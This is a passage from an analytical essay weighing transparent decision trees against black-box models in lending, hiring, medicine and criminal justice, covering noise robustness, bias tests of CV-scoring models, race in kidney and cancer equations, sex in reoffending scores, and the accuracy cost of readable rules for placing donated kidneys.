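If black boxes handled noise much worse than trees, that would still be a good reason to prefer trees. In 2022 the evidence partly suggested that they did. Grinsztajn and colleagues (2022), in *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on tabular data?*, began by showing that uninformative variables are common. They ranked the variables in each dataset by importance and trained gradient-boosted trees on only the least important ones. Predictions were very poor with the bottom 20 per cent of variables and still quite poor with the bottom half.

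They then compared several types of model while removing or adding useless columns. Removing them narrowed the gap between ordinary neural networks and the better models, and adding more widened it. This is probably because an ordinary network starts by mixing all the columns in weighted sums and has to learn from limited data to give the useless ones almost no weight, while a tree can leave them out by never splitting on them.

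But the tree-based models in that comparison included boosted ones, which nobody can read, and a transformer (a neural network that learns how much weight to give each input) was about as robust as the trees. The advantage came from how a model selects its inputs, so a black-box model can have it too.

More recent studies support this. Hu and Ghelichi (2026), in *Noise Immunity in In-Context Tabular Learning*, tested TabPFN, a transformer pretrained on millions of synthetic tables, at the Canadian bank TD. They gave it 1,500 synthetic cases with two informative columns and added random columns, raising the total from 4 to 512. It ranked cases with consistently high accuracy, and the two informative columns always received the most attention. It also performed well when up to 128 of the 512 columns were distorted copies of the informative ones, where a small tree may well swap one variable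 for another.

In another test, they flipped up to 35 per cent of the outcomes at random and reported that TabPFN remained robust. But random errors are easier to handle because they affect every group alike. In the bank example, only 10 per cent of the records were wrong, but all the errors favoured men.

*A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) compares TabPFN, a neural network, with XGBoost, a popular program for gradient-boosted trees, on 49 datasets. Under a condition called "noise_pad", which presumably adds columns of noise, average scores fell only slightly, from 0.854 to 0.845 for TabPFN and from 0.828 to 0.821 for XGBoost. The weakness that Grinsztajn and colleagues found in ordinary neural networks is therefore no longer a general argument against using neural networks on tables, or against black-box models in general.

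Black boxes built from trees can also have CART's faults. A random forest averages the predictions of many trees, each grown on a random sample of the records. In another simulation, Strobl and colleagues gave forests one informative yes-or-no variable and the same four useless variables. The best possible rule would have been wrong 30 per cent of the time. A forest of CART trees was wrong 40 per cent of the time, and a forest of conditional inference trees 34 per cent. Averaging many trees did not cancel the bias toward variables with many categories, because every tree in the forest had it.

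Small trees keep one advantage that average accuracy doesn't measure. When a pruned tree leaves out gender, and no surrogate uses it, gender cannot affect anyone's result. Hu and Ghelichi found that the random columns contributed a negligible amount to TabPFN's predictions, but even a contribution too small to matter on average can change an individual decision. If a lender refuses everyone above 30 per cent estimated risk, adding half a percentage point would lead it to refuse an applicant at 29.8 per cent. The lender can get the same guarantee about gender from a black box by deleting the column, but a tree can also leave out useless variables that nobody thought to delete.

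### Text and images have no column to delete

A CV or an x-ray isn't divided into variables, so anything in it that correlated with the outcome in past cases can affect a model's result, even if no one has named it. The x-ray network that relied on the word "portable" used a variable that no hospital would have put in a table. If a patient's race leaves traces in an image, deleting race from the hospital's database won't remove them.

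The only practical test is to change something irrelevant and see whether the result changes. Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues (2026) did this for hiring in *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?*, using 572 real CVs for 11 jobs, all without names. They changed a CV only by adding one line at the top, which gave the candidate's gender, ethnicity or region of origin, or a name that suggested one of these. Four models scored each version from 0 to 100 on criteria such as skills and experience. Two of them, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol, are general language models. The other two, JEV and Laya, are "decision models", which return probabilities for a fixed set of answers instead of writing text.

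Ul Haq and colleagues also scored the unchanged CVs seven times, to find out how much the results varied for no reason at all. The table shows how many candidates dropped out of the top five for a job:

| Model | Identical CVs, scored again | After adding one line |
|---|---|---|
| JEV | 2.9% | 0–8.2% |
| Laya | 0% | 11.8–23.5% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 18.3% | 3.7–14.8% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 29.6% | 24.5–50.0% |

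JEV's scores depended very slightly on the added line. The largest effect was that candidates described as African scored 0.37 points higher than those described as North American. Black candidates scored 0.2 points higher than white ones, and candidates with Asian names scored 0.11 points lower than those with white names. JEV's scores were consistent enough for such small effects to be statistically significant.

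Laya gave identical results every time, but adding almost any line, including "Gender: Male", moved most candidates down a place or two. So adding a line seems to have mattered more than the line's content. In a separate test, Laya was barely better than chance at telling suitable candidates from unsuitable ones.

The two GPT models showed no statistically significant effect of gender, ethnicity or origin on scores. But Luna's scores for unchanged CVs varied about eight times as much as JEV's, so a bias as small as JEV's would have been hard to detect. Adding a line changed the GPT models' shortlists about as much as rerunning the unchanged CVs did, and in Sol's case less. For a candidate near the cut-off, the result therefore depended partly on which run the employer used. The choice of run is a clear example of a non-diagnostic variable, and it can't affect the result of a decision tree,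 which gives the same answer to the same facts every time.

Ul Haq and colleagues caution that real CVs also reveal people's backgrounds through schools, affiliations and career gaps, which a single added line doesn't capture. An employer could avoid some of this by having staff extract a few job-related facts from each CV and putting only those through a small tree. Anyone could check the tree's named variables, but the extracted facts would already include any prejudice in how staff read the CVs.

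## Whether race and gender carry information, and what removing them does

A good tree-building method leaves gender out if gender adds nothing to the other facts about a person. People who recommend trees as a remedy for discrimination often assume that this is the case, and that race adds nothing either. In medicine and criminal justice, researchers have checked, and the answer depends on the outcome and on what else the model knows. (A very short rule can also make group membership informative by leaving out other facts, as Kleinberg and Mullainathan showed.)

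A variable can help predict an outcome without causing it. In one large American study, black participants developed bowel cancer more often than white participants with similar habits and medical histories. Race therefore helped to predict cancer, but less screening or worse access to care could explain the difference. Even if a variable predicts well, a judge or lender may have no right to use it.

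### The kidney equation

Kidneys filter a waste product called creatinine out of the blood. Measuring the filtration rate directly is laborious, so doctors usually estimate it from a blood test. The result is the eGFR, or estimated glomerular filtration rate. For a man with more than 0.9 mg of creatinine per decilitre of blood, the equation published in 2009 was:

eGFR = 141 × (creatinine/0.9)^−1.209 × 0.993^age × 1.159 if the patient is black

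The version for women has slightly different constants. Anyone with a calculator can apply the equation, so it is as transparent as a model can be.

Suppose two men aged 50, one black and one white, both have a creatinine level of 3.7. The equation gives the white man a rate of 18.0 and the black man a rate of 20.8. In the United States, patients can start accruing waiting time for a kidney transplant once their rate drops below 20, according to *Care of Adults with Advanced Chronic Kidney Disease*. Only the white man can start accruing waiting time, although both men have the same creatinine level.

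The developers added the last factor because black people in their data had more creatinine than white people with the same measured filtration rate. *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction* calls the explanation offered at the time, that black Americans have more muscle, a conjecture. An earlier equation from 1999 had a similar factor, so laboratories adjusted for race for more than twenty years.

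Researchers still dispute whether the factor made the estimates more accurate. *Association of the Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate With vs Without a Coefficient* followed black patients with kidney disease and found that estimates with the factor matched measured rates less closely than estimates without it, and were too high near the transplant threshold. An earlier analysis had found the opposite across the whole range of kidney function. Even if the factor was right on average, clinics applied the same number to everyone they recorded as black and had no agreed way to treat patients of mixed descent.

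In 2019 several US organisations began to reconsider the race factor. *Use of Race in Kidney Function Estimation* recounts that the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology set up a task force the following year, which spent ten months comparing 26 ways of estimating kidney function. Some participants thought dropping race would put politics ahead of science, while others thought a yes-or-no box for race had never been scientific. In September 2021 the task force recommended a new equation that uses only creatinine, age and sex.

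The new equation's developers removed the factor and refitted the other numbers, so both men in the example now get an estimate of 19.1. The change lowers the estimate for black patients and raises it for everyone else, so some white patients now qualify for a transplant later than before.

Deleting the factor without changing anything else would have had a larger effect on diagnosis. According to *Prevalence of Chronic Kidney Disease Among Black Individuals in the US*, it would raise the share of black adults classified as having chronic kidney disease from 5.8 to 10.4 per cent, an increase of about 981,000 people.

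The effect on transplants is better documented. In the study of black patients with kidney disease, the factor raised the estimate by 4.8 points on average, but without it patients reached the threshold of 20 a median of 1.9 years sooner. Since July 2022 the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which runs the national waiting list, has required hospitals to use the race-free calculation. Since January 2023 a second policy has given black candidates already on the list the waiting time that OPTN says they would have had without the factor. Within six months more than 6,100 people had regained waiting time, according to UNOS's *New monitoring data shows kidney policies aimed at reducing health disparities* (2023).

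Khazanchi and colleagues evaluated the second policy in March 2026, using records of 181,314 transplant candidates. Hospitals had credited 21,119 people with a total of 51,061 extra years, a median of 1.7 each, ConsultantLive reports. The policy was associated with 5.3 more transplants per 1,000 listings among black candidates, according to a summary by epocrates, and with no significant change in the rate for other candidates, according to Particle.news. But other candidates outnumber black candidates by more than two to one. If they lost as many transplants as black candidates gained, their loss per listing would be less than half the size of that gain, and harder to detect.

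Most people who qualified for extra time did not get it. Particle.news reports that fewer than a third of eligible black candidates received it, and points to late diagnoses and to some hospitals being less able than others to retrieve old lab results.

### What readability contributed to the change

The race factor was easy to attack because it was easy to see. It was a checkbox, as the headline of The Markup's *Is the patient Black? Check this box for yes* (2025) shows, and a patient who learned about it could work out how it changed her result. DUO's formula for Dutch students included only education, age and distance, so reading it would not reveal the ethnic disparity.

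Readability also made the remedy practical. A hospital could apply the new equation to a patient's old creatinine results and find the date when the patient's estimated kidney function would have dropped below 20. Nobody outside Northpointe could do this for prisoners with faulty COMPAS scores. However, the owner of a black box could do it by rerunning the old cases, if it had kept the model and the records.

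But doctors could read the factor for two decades before the profession dropped it, and they couldn't tell from reading it whether 1.159 was the right number. Checking that required studies that measured filtration directly. The equation also came with a plausible explanation about muscle, which probably made the factor look physiological to many readers.

### When removing race can hurt the patients it is meant to help

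Lung-function tests had a similar correction. Older reference values assumed that healthy black people have smaller lungs, so the same measurement counted as more normal in a black patient than in a white one. Without the correction, doctors diagnose more black patients with impaired lungs. The diagnosis can lead to earlier treatment or a disability payment, but it can also lead a surgeon to decide that someone with lung cancer is too frail for an operation.

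Khor, Haupt and colleagues (2023) measured this trade-off in *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence*, using the records of 4,230 patients in southern California who had had surgery to remove bowel cancer. Within three years, the cancer came back in 9.5 per cent of white patients, 13.8 per cent of black patients, 13.0 per cent of Hispanic patients and 12.5 per cent of Asian and Pacific Islander patients. They fitted one model with race and one without, and flagged patients for closer monitoring if their predicted risk was above 5 per cent.

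| Patients | Recurrences missed, without race → with race | False alarms, without race → with race |
|---|---|---|
| White | 3.1% → 7.9% | 69.1% → 64.1% |
| Black | 8.3% → 7.0% | 65.0% → 74.9% |
| Hispanic | 12.0% → 9.2% | 70.0% → 75.7% |
| Asian and Pacific Islander | 10.0% → 1.6% | 64.4% → 81.9% |

Leaving race out means missing more recurrences in all three minority groups, and Khor and colleagues warn that it could worsen care for them. Their figures are less clear for black patients. About 76 of the 554 black patients had a recurrence, so adding race catches roughly one more recurrence and causes about 47 more false alarms. A 5 per cent threshold implies that missing a recurrence is as bad as 19 false alarms. By that standard, adding race makes black patients slightly worse off, and Khor and colleagues' net benefit calculation gives the same result (70.9 per cent of the achievable maximum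 with race, 72.5 without). Adding race makes Hispanic and Asian patients better off and white patients worse off.

Race can also indicate how reliable another variable is. *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* (Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson, 2024) studied 77,836 adults in the south-eastern United States, 69 per cent of them black, who had never had bowel cancer. A family history of the disease is a well-known risk factor, but only 5.9 per cent of black participants reported one, compared with 8.4 per cent of white participants, and more black participants said they didn't know. A reported family history multiplied the odds of developing bowel cancer within ten years by 1.74 among white participants but made almost no difference among black participants (an odds ratio of 0.98).

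A model without race has to give family history the same weight for everybody. That weight was 1.26, which is too low for white participants and too high for black ones. When Zink and colleagues added race to the model, both by itself and in combination with family history, black people's share of the half of participants with the highest predicted risk rose from 66.1 to 74.4 per cent. A screening programme that removed race would therefore offer fewer places to black patients, who had slightly more cancer.

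Zink and colleagues attribute much of this to unrecorded family histories, and *Association of Disparities in Family History and Family Cancer History*, which covers 522,105 patients, confirms that such records differ by race. But missing reports can't explain all of it. Suppose a tenth of people have an affected relative and a 4 per cent risk of cancer, while everyone else has a 2 per cent risk. With complete records, family history multiplies the odds by 2.04. If half of the affected relatives go unrecorded at random, the figure only falls to 1.94, because the people who do report one are still at higher risk. A fall to 0.98 would also require false reports, a difference in screening or some other cause. Among people who reported no family history, black participants also had 1.38 times the odds of cancer. So the model may be using race for more than correcting bad data, and the main effect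 of race would remain even if every family history were complete.

The gain in accuracy was tiny. The chance that the model ranks a random person who gets cancer above a random person who doesn't rose from 60.6 to 61.3 per cent. Short rules drop variables that add little accuracy. Only 1.4 per cent of participants developed cancer within ten years, so a CART tree judged by its number of errors would predict "no cancer" for practically everyone, and pruning would remove race along with most other variables. But including a variable that adds almost nothing to average accuracy can still change who gets many of the places in a screening programme.

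### Sex and the risk of reoffending

In criminal justice, the clearest evidence that a protected attribute carries information concerns sex. Palo Alto University's *Gender Equality is an Inequality in Risk Assessment* summarises a 2016 study by Skeem, Monahan and Lowenkamp of 14,310 federal offenders. They examined the Post Conviction Risk Assessment (PCRA), which probation officers use to decide how much supervision and help someone needs. The score ignores sex. Among people with a "moderate" score, 52 per cent of the men and 37 per cent of the women were arrested again. At the same score, men were 2.27 times as likely as women to be arrested for a violent crime.

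Race, unlike sex, added little to the PCRA score as a predictor of arrest. In an earlier study of more than 34,000 offenders, black and white people with the same score had roughly the same chance of another arrest.

Arrests are an imperfect measure of offending, however. If police arrest black people more readily for the same conduct, equal arrest rates at a given score would mean that black people with that score offend less. Part of the gap between men and women could also arise because police arrest women less readily. But Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, note that researchers consider arrests for violence less prone to such bias, and the gap between the sexes is widest for those arrests.

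Corbett-Davies and Goel found the same pattern in the Florida COMPAS data. Among people who scored seven, fewer than half of the women reoffended, compared with more than 60 per cent of the men. Women with a seven reoffended about as often as men with a five. Suppose a judge considers a crime twice as bad as a detention, and so detains anyone whose risk is at least 50 per cent. If most defendants are men, the average risk among people who score seven will be above 50 per cent, and the judge will detain the women too, although their risk is below the threshold. Corbett-Davies and Goel call this discrimination against women. They add that a court could detain fewer people without more crime if it used a score that took sex into account.

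A small tree that omits sex has the same problem as any other score that omits it. Rudin's three-rule model avoids part of this problem by predicting arrest for men aged 18 to 20 but not for women of that age. Even if the prediction is accurate, whether a court may treat a young man more harshly for being male is a legal and moral question.

Eric Loomis raised that question when he appealed his sentence. Besides objecting to the secrecy of COMPAS, he argued that its use of sex violated his right to due process. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected this argument in *State v. Loomis* (2016). It reasoned that a score that ignores sex will misclassify both men and women, so using sex serves accuracy rather than a discriminatory purpose. It also found that Loomis hadn't shown that the sentencing judge relied on his sex.

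The Wisconsin court didn't decide whether the state may use accurate generalisations about men in this way, because Loomis made no claim under equal protection, a separate constitutional right. He did cite a 1976 equal-protection case, in which the US Supreme Court struck down an Oklahoma law that let women buy weak beer at 18 but made men wait until 21, even though the state had statistics about young men's drinking.

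The court also did not know how COMPAS used sex. Loomis thought it counted being male as a risk factor, while the state thought it only ranked each person against others of the same sex. Counting maleness as a risk factor would raise his score, but ranking him only against other men would lower it if men's raw scores are higher on average, as they are on the PCRA. In that case, ranking women only against women would make them look riskier, which is the error that the court thought the use of sex prevented. Publishing the formula would have resolved the dispute. The court instead required reports containing a COMPAS score to include a warning to judges about the formula's secrecy and other limitations.

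### A test that every group must pass

If removing an attribute hurts some groups and keeping it hurts others, a reasonable rule is to use it only where nobody's predictions get worse. Ustun, Liu and Parkes (2019), in *Fairness without Harm*, turn this into two conditions. Write R_g(h) for the error rate of model h among members of group g, h₀ for a model that ignores group membership, and h_g for the predictions that group g receives when the model uses it. Then for every group g and every other group g′:

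R_g(h_g) ≤ R_g(h₀) and R_g(h_g) ≤ R_g(h_g′)

The first condition, which Ustun and colleagues call rationality, is that every group's predictions are at least as accurate as they would be without data on group membership. The second, envy-freeness, is that no group would get more accurate predictions if its members claimed to belong to another group. Both conditions concern the error rate for new people, so anyone testing them has to use cases that the models weren't trained on.

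The first condition can fail even when the attribute improves accuracy overall. Suriyakumar, Ghassemi and Ustun (2022), in *When Personalization Harms Performance*, fitted a logistic regression to detect sleep apnoea, a breathing disorder, in 1,152 patients. Adding age and sex changed the error rates in the training data as follows:

| Group | Without age and sex | With age and sex |
|---|---|---|
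| Women under 30 | 38.1% | 26.8% |
| Men under 30 | 23.9% | 26.7% |
| Women 30 to 60 | 30.3% | 29.1% |
| Men 30 to 60 | 15.4% | 15.2% |
| Women over 60 | 19.3% | 21.9% |
| Men over 60 | 11.0% | 8.2% |
| Everyone | 20.4% | 19.4% |

Young men and older women do worse. The regression has one weight for sex and one for each age band, so it can't represent an effect specific to older women. A tree could by splitting on sex and then age, but it would have few patients in each leaf. The numbers are already small, since the loss among older women is about three people out of 123.

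Suriyakumar and colleagues found at least one significant violation in four of the six medical datasets they tested with this kind of regression. They used a lenient significance level of 10 per cent, so some of these violations may be due to chance. In a separate study of 2,066 intensive-care patients with acute kidney injury, they found that adding race and sex to a model that predicts death lowered the error rate by 8.1 percentage points for white men but raised it by 2.7 points for black men. A hospital can fix this by using the model without race and sex for groups whose error rate rises. The check requires fitting only one extra model and works for black boxes as well as trees, but the hospital needs to record race to run it.

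Ustun and colleagues also built a method that applies the test automatically. It grows trees that split people by protected attributes, fits a separate weighted sum in each leaf, and discards any tree that significantly harms a group in held-out data. On five datasets, covering income, rearrest, violent rearrest, sleep apnoea and lung cancer, the final models had no significant violations. These models are readable and use race or sex deliberately, rather than relying on a tree to leave them out.

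The test has a serious flaw because it measures accuracy against records that may be wrong. In the earlier example, the bank's staff left half of the men's defaults out of the records. Measured against those records, a rule that ignores gender gets 10 of the 50 women and 12 of the 50 men wrong. A rule that refuses women who missed a payment, but no men, gets 10 of each wrong. Neither group has more errors than before, and neither would have fewer under the other's rule, so the test accepts a rule that favours men.

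The test also assumes that people want accurate predictions. Patients usually do, but a man awaiting sentence would rather have the lower score a woman would get, even if it understates his risk. Ustun and colleagues therefore propose the test for fields like medicine, and consider equal treatment or equal results more suitable for hiring and sentencing.

### Medical guidance in 2026

Medicine is mostly moving towards removing race. A growing number of specialties and institutions have abandoned race-based tools, according to KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026). The bowel cancer studies are a reason to check each tool separately before removing race from it. Suriyakumar and colleagues would include race only where those who want to keep it can show evidence that it helps.

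The change is incomplete even for kidneys. Doctors also use eGFR to set doses of drugs that the kidneys clear, and a lower estimate can mean a smaller dose or no drug at all, one of the concerns raised with the task force. In June 2026 the National Kidney Foundation and US pharmacy organisations called for race-free estimates in medication decisions too. *From Equation to Equity* (McGovern, 2026) reports that health systems have adopted the 2021 equation unevenly. A black patient's dose may therefore still depend on which hospital fills the prescription.

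## Whether transparent models lose accuracy

Adding race to a bowel cancer model changed how well it ranked patients by less than a percentage point. Cutting a model down to a handful of questions might reduce accuracy much more, and some of the extra mistakes would be loans refused to people who would have repaid them. Leo Breiman, one of the four inventors of CART, thought that simple models are generally less accurate. In 2001 he gave trees, his own method, an A+ for interpretability but a B for prediction. He called the conflict between simplicity and accuracy the Occam dilemma. He responded with the random forest, which predicts better than a single tree but which nobody can read.

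Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit-scoring models at Fair Isaac, the company behind the FICO score, replied that he had seen no such conflict. His models used 27 to 36 variables, and all did equally well on held-out borrowers. Small adjustments for overlapping groups of borrowers did not improve his scorecard. The scorecard also slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 connection weights that a colleague had built on the same data. Breiman answered that Fair Isaac's method was an exception, but Rudin, who recounts the exchange, thinks it was the norm.

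Hoadley's model, which he called the Fat Scorecard, had about thirty variables, so it was much larger than a four-question tree. A readable model might match a black box even if a small tree can't, and the evidence is much stronger for readable models in general than for small trees.

### Why noisy outcomes favour simple models

Rudin attributes Hoadley's result to noise in outcomes such as default. Suppose one model is wrong about 10 per cent of borrowers and another about 15 per cent, and then job losses and windfalls that neither model could predict reverse a fifth of the outcomes at random. The better model's error rate rises to 26 per cent (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2) and the other's to 29 per cent, so the gap shrinks from 5 points to 3. The standard error of the better model's rate, measured on 100 borrowers, also grows from 3 points to 4.4. The lender therefore needs data on many more borrowers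 to tell which model is better. If "good" means within 3 points of the best, both models are now in the Rashomon set.

Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, turn this into a four-step argument. Noise makes a model's errors more variable, and more variable errors mean that a model can do much worse on new people than on the training data. For models in the Rashomon set, they prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

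error on new people − error on training data ≤ 2L/(3n) + √(2σ²L/n), where L = log(|R|/δ)

Here n is the number of records, σ² is the largest error variance among the good models, and |R| is the number of good models. More noise raises σ², which allows a larger gap.

In the third step, an analyst who sees in cross-validation that deep trees do badly on held-out cases will choose shallower ones. Semenova and colleagues simulated this by adding random errors to the outcomes in four real datasets. As they added more errors, cross-validation chose shallower CART trees. In the last step, the analyst finds that a larger share of the simpler models are good. In 14 datasets, the share of all possible trees that came close to the best fell as the permitted depth rose from one question to seven, because each extra level adds many more bad trees than good ones.

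A large set of good models is likely to include some simpler ones. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, illustrate this with 100,000 models, of which 1 per cent are good. If 526 of the 100,000 are simple and are spread at random among them, the chance that at least one simple model is good exceeds 99 per cent.

*Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) points out that even if a complicated process produced the data, an analyst with noisy outcomes would still have to simplify the model to avoid fitting the noise.

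### What the argument takes for granted

Semenova, Rudin and Parr acknowledge that simple models aren't a random sample of all models. Their more realistic theorem requires every good complex model to have a simple model close to it, and small changes in a model to cause only small changes in its error. It also requires the set of good models to be wide enough to contain those simple models. They say most of these conditions are hard to check in practice. An earlier theorem assumes that a simple model is nearly as accurate as the best complex one on people not yet seen, an assumption that can't be checked at all.

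Even if many small trees are good, they may not be as good as a black box. The calculations for different depths count a tree as good if it comes close to the best tree of the same depth. A thousand four-question trees could be nearly as good as the best four-question tree, and all of them could still be worse than a boosted model. The analyst compares simple models with complex ones only during cross-validation, and the result depends on the amount of data. In the formula above, a hundred times as many records makes the main term about ten times smaller. A national lender with millions of past loans can therefore justify a more complicated model than a clinic with 500 patients, even if the outcomes are equally noisy.

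An analyst can also deal with noise by averaging many trees in a random forest instead of simplifying the model, since the errors that noise causes in one tree tend to cancel those in another. An older study, *Interpreting Predictive Models for Human-in-the-Loop Analytics* by Bastani, Bastani and Kim, predicted diabetes from the medical records of 578 patients, with 382 variables for each. A random forest was significantly more accurate than a decision tree, a list of rules or a regression with few variables, even though so little data should have favoured simple models.

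Semenova and her co-authors suggest a practical test in the 2019 paper. If several standard methods perform about equally well on a dataset, the Rashomon set is probably large, and the hard search for a readable model is likely to succeed. If their performance differs clearly, there is less reason to expect a simple model to match the best of them. They don't present this as proof, and according to the 2023 paper, the evidence linking noise to the number of good models is mostly experimental.

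### CART and the best small tree

Rudin also objects that Breiman graded only CART, which is one method of building decision trees. In the earlier example, default depended on the combination of job type and loan type. CART picks one question at a time, and neither question improved the predictions on its own. A program that compares whole trees would find the three-question tree that predicts every outcome.

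Comparing whole trees takes a lot of computation. With forty yes-or-no variables, CART evaluates at most 270 questions to grow a tree three levels deep (40 at the top, 39 in each of two groups, then 38 in each of four), but about 127 billion different trees have that shape. Newer programs use mathematical bounds to discard most of them without evaluating them. If the first few questions guarantee more errors than the best tree found so far, the program can skip every tree that begins with them. Rudin's program CORELS, which builds short lists of if-then rules, found the best list for the Florida reoffending data in less than a minute. She writes that older methods might use 200 conditions where five would be just as accurate.

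It is less clear that a better search makes trees more accurate. Rudin herself mentions reports that in 2017 CART often matched or beat one company's software for optimising trees. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared sixteen transparent methods on 216 datasets. Seven of the methods, including ordinary greedy trees and provably optimal ones, predicted yes-or-no outcomes in 79 of the datasets. None of the seven was consistently best, and nothing that Billa and colleagues measured about a dataset reliably predicted which would do best. When the task was to predict a number, explainable boosting machines and a method that searches for a short formula did lead.

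Optimised trees therefore seem mainly to reach the same accuracy with fewer questions. That is useful if the applicant is supposed to read the tree, but it doesn't show that a small tree can match a boosted model's accuracy.

### Reoffending and credit scores

The best-known evidence for simple rules is a comparison with COMPAS. In Broward County, Florida, Rudin's three-rule list had true and false positive rates similar to those of COMPAS. But experts designed COMPAS by hand instead of using a program to fit it to past cases, so a rule list can match it and still be less accurate than a good black box.

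Other comparisons were more demanding. In 2018 Julia Dressel and Hany Farid found that a formula using only age and the number of previous convictions was right about 67 per cent of the time on the Florida data, compared with 65 per cent for COMPAS. A more flexible model they fitted to seven variables did no better. Reoffending is a very noisy outcome, and about a third of the predictions were wrong whatever the method. In 2022 Wang, Han, Patel and Rudin used records from Florida and Kentucky to predict several types of crime, and again some transparent models did as well as black boxes. They also concluded that courts need separate models for different places. However, these studies are old by the standards of the field, and none of them tested a network pretrained on large collections of tables.

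In credit, the usual example is a 2018 competition in which FICO asked entrants to build a black box that predicted default and then explain it. One team instead submitted a transparent model that added up readable contributions, and won a prize. Rudin reports that black boxes and transparent models performed equally well on the data. Like the Fat Scorecard, that team's model was not a small tree. In 2026, Baesens and colleagues found that pretrained networks achieved the best average results in credit risk. The tie predates that finding, so a lender can't assume that it still holds.

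### Placing donated kidneys

*When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (Pollack, Daillak and colleagues, October 2026) measures how much accuracy is lost when readable rules are used to predict which donated kidneys will be hard to place. Nearly 30 per cent of the kidneys recovered from deceased donors in the United States never reach a patient. Many are usable, but they deteriorate while organ procurement organisations offer them to one patient after another. These organisations can skip the official order for a kidney that looks hard to place, which may save the kidney but is unfair to the patients they pass over. The researchers therefore trained models on 100,674 kidneys to predict whether a patient would accept a kidney within the first 100 offers, and tested them on another 21,574.

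| Model | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Standard donor-quality score alone | 73.9% |
| One CART tree | 78.8% |
| Random forest | 80.1% |
| Readable rules, with XGBoost for unclear cases | 80.2% |
| XGBoost (gradient-boosted trees) | 81.5% |

The CART tree achieves nearly two-thirds of XGBoost's improvement over the donor score, but it makes about 580 more mistakes on the test kidneys. The methods also differ clearly from one another, which by the test in the 2019 paper is a sign that a simple model may not catch up. (Pollack and colleagues didn't try an optimised tree, which might have narrowed the gap.)

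Their main system combines the CART tree with 80 rules taken from the random forest. Each part estimates a range for the chance of early acceptance and recommends an action only if the whole range is above or below two-thirds. They chose this threshold because they count leaving a hard-to-place kidney in the normal order as twice as bad as taking an easy-to-place one out of it. For example, the tree estimates the chance at 3 to 7 per cent if the donor score is above 90.5 (higher is worse), more than 20 per cent of the kidney's filters are scarred and at least 10 per cent of its vessels show damage. The system then recommends skipping the official order.

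These rules settled 93.5 per cent of the test cases, and XGBoost, used in place of a human expert, settled the other 6.5 per cent. The average cost of a decision was 9.1 per cent higher than with XGBoost alone. In the 79.4 per cent of cases where the tree and the forest rules both supported the same action, the cost was only 4.8 per cent higher. About two-thirds of the extra cost came from the 14.2 per cent of kidneys where only one of them was confident. Using XGBoost for those kidneys too would remove that part of the extra cost, but the readable rules would then settle only about 79 per cent of cases.

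Among 2,738 kidneys of reasonable quality that were thrown away, the combined system would have flagged 1,920 for faster placement and XGBoost 2,079. Using the combined system for its readable rules, instead of XGBoost, might therefore have meant that up to 159 fewer of these kidneys went to patients.

The system is also less readable than one might expect from the figure of 93.5 per cent. After Pollack and colleagues merged similar branches, there were still 113 rules that settled cases. Bastani and colleagues noticed in their user studies that people struggled with trees of more than 32 leaves. A surgeon could check the rules that apply to one kidney, but hardly anyone could hold all 113 in mind.

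The ability to check individual rules may still justify some loss of accuracy here, because the models learn which kidneys hospitals accepted, not which ones would have worked. Pollack and colleagues had an AI agent compare the 113 rules with medical research. It recommended keeping 62, referring 43 to doctors and reversing eight. Six of those eight concern donors with acute kidney injury. Hospitals tend to refuse these donors' kidneys, although recent studies suggest that they often do well after transplant. If the agent is right, a model that predicted hospitals' past refusals more accurately would give worse advice about these kidneys. Doctors have not yet properly reviewed the agent's recommendations.

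### Benchmarks in 2026

A single study can favor one method, so researchers also compare models on many datasets at once. *TabArena* (2025), a continually updated benchmark, began with 16 models and 51 datasets chosen from more than a thousand. Neural networks, including pretrained ones, matched or outperformed gradient-boosted trees. Rudin wrote in the same year that complex neural networks "haven't made a dent" on many noisy problems, and gave the Rashomon set as the reason they can't. The *TabArena* results make that claim hard to maintain for tabular data in general.

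The benchmark offers little help to anyone choosing a small tree, because it doesn't currently include a standalone decision tree. *Explaining Tabular Foundation Model Differences Through Meta-Features* (2026) lists the current models, which include newer pretrained networks, several kinds of boosted trees, explainable boosting machines and logistic regression.

A health study from September 2026 shows how close the more flexible transparent models can come. Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026), in *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, used a US telephone survey of 442,067 people to predict who had ever had a heart attack. They measured accuracy by the AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random person who has had one above a random person who hasn't. Five of their ten models were:

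| Model | AUC, all 39 variables | AUC, without two variables that reveal a diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8911 | 0.8405 |
| Explainable boosting machine | 0.8927 | 0.8430 |
| XGBoost | 0.8930 | 0.8430 |
| CatBoost (another boosted model) | 0.8933 | 0.8439 |
| TabICL (pretrained network) | 0.8933 | 0.8440 |

Without the two variables, the explainable boosting machine trails the best black box by 0.001, ranking one more pair in a thousand wrongly. It scored 88,413 people in a tenth of a second, while TabICL took 19 minutes. When Bin Tareaf and colleagues applied the models unchanged to the following year's survey, accuracy changed by no more than 0.002.

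The two variables were an earlier diagnosis of heart disease and a chest scan, both of which often follow from the heart attack the model is supposed to detect. They make a model look good without helping anyone find undiagnosed patients. Removing them lowered every model's score by about 0.05, fifty times the gap between the explainable boosting machine and TabICL. The training data covered more than 265,000 people, so a shortage of records can't explain why the simpler models did so well. Most of the variables, such as age and smoking, probably add to the risk separately, in which case a model that adds up separate contributions loses almost no accuracy.

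That won't be true of every dataset. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.917 for a black box and 0.900 for a transparent model that adds up smooth curves. The transparent model therefore ranked 17 more pairs in a thousand wrongly, which is a small loss but 17 times the loss in the heart attack study. The paper describes the loss as real and suggests keeping the black box and explaining it afterwards.

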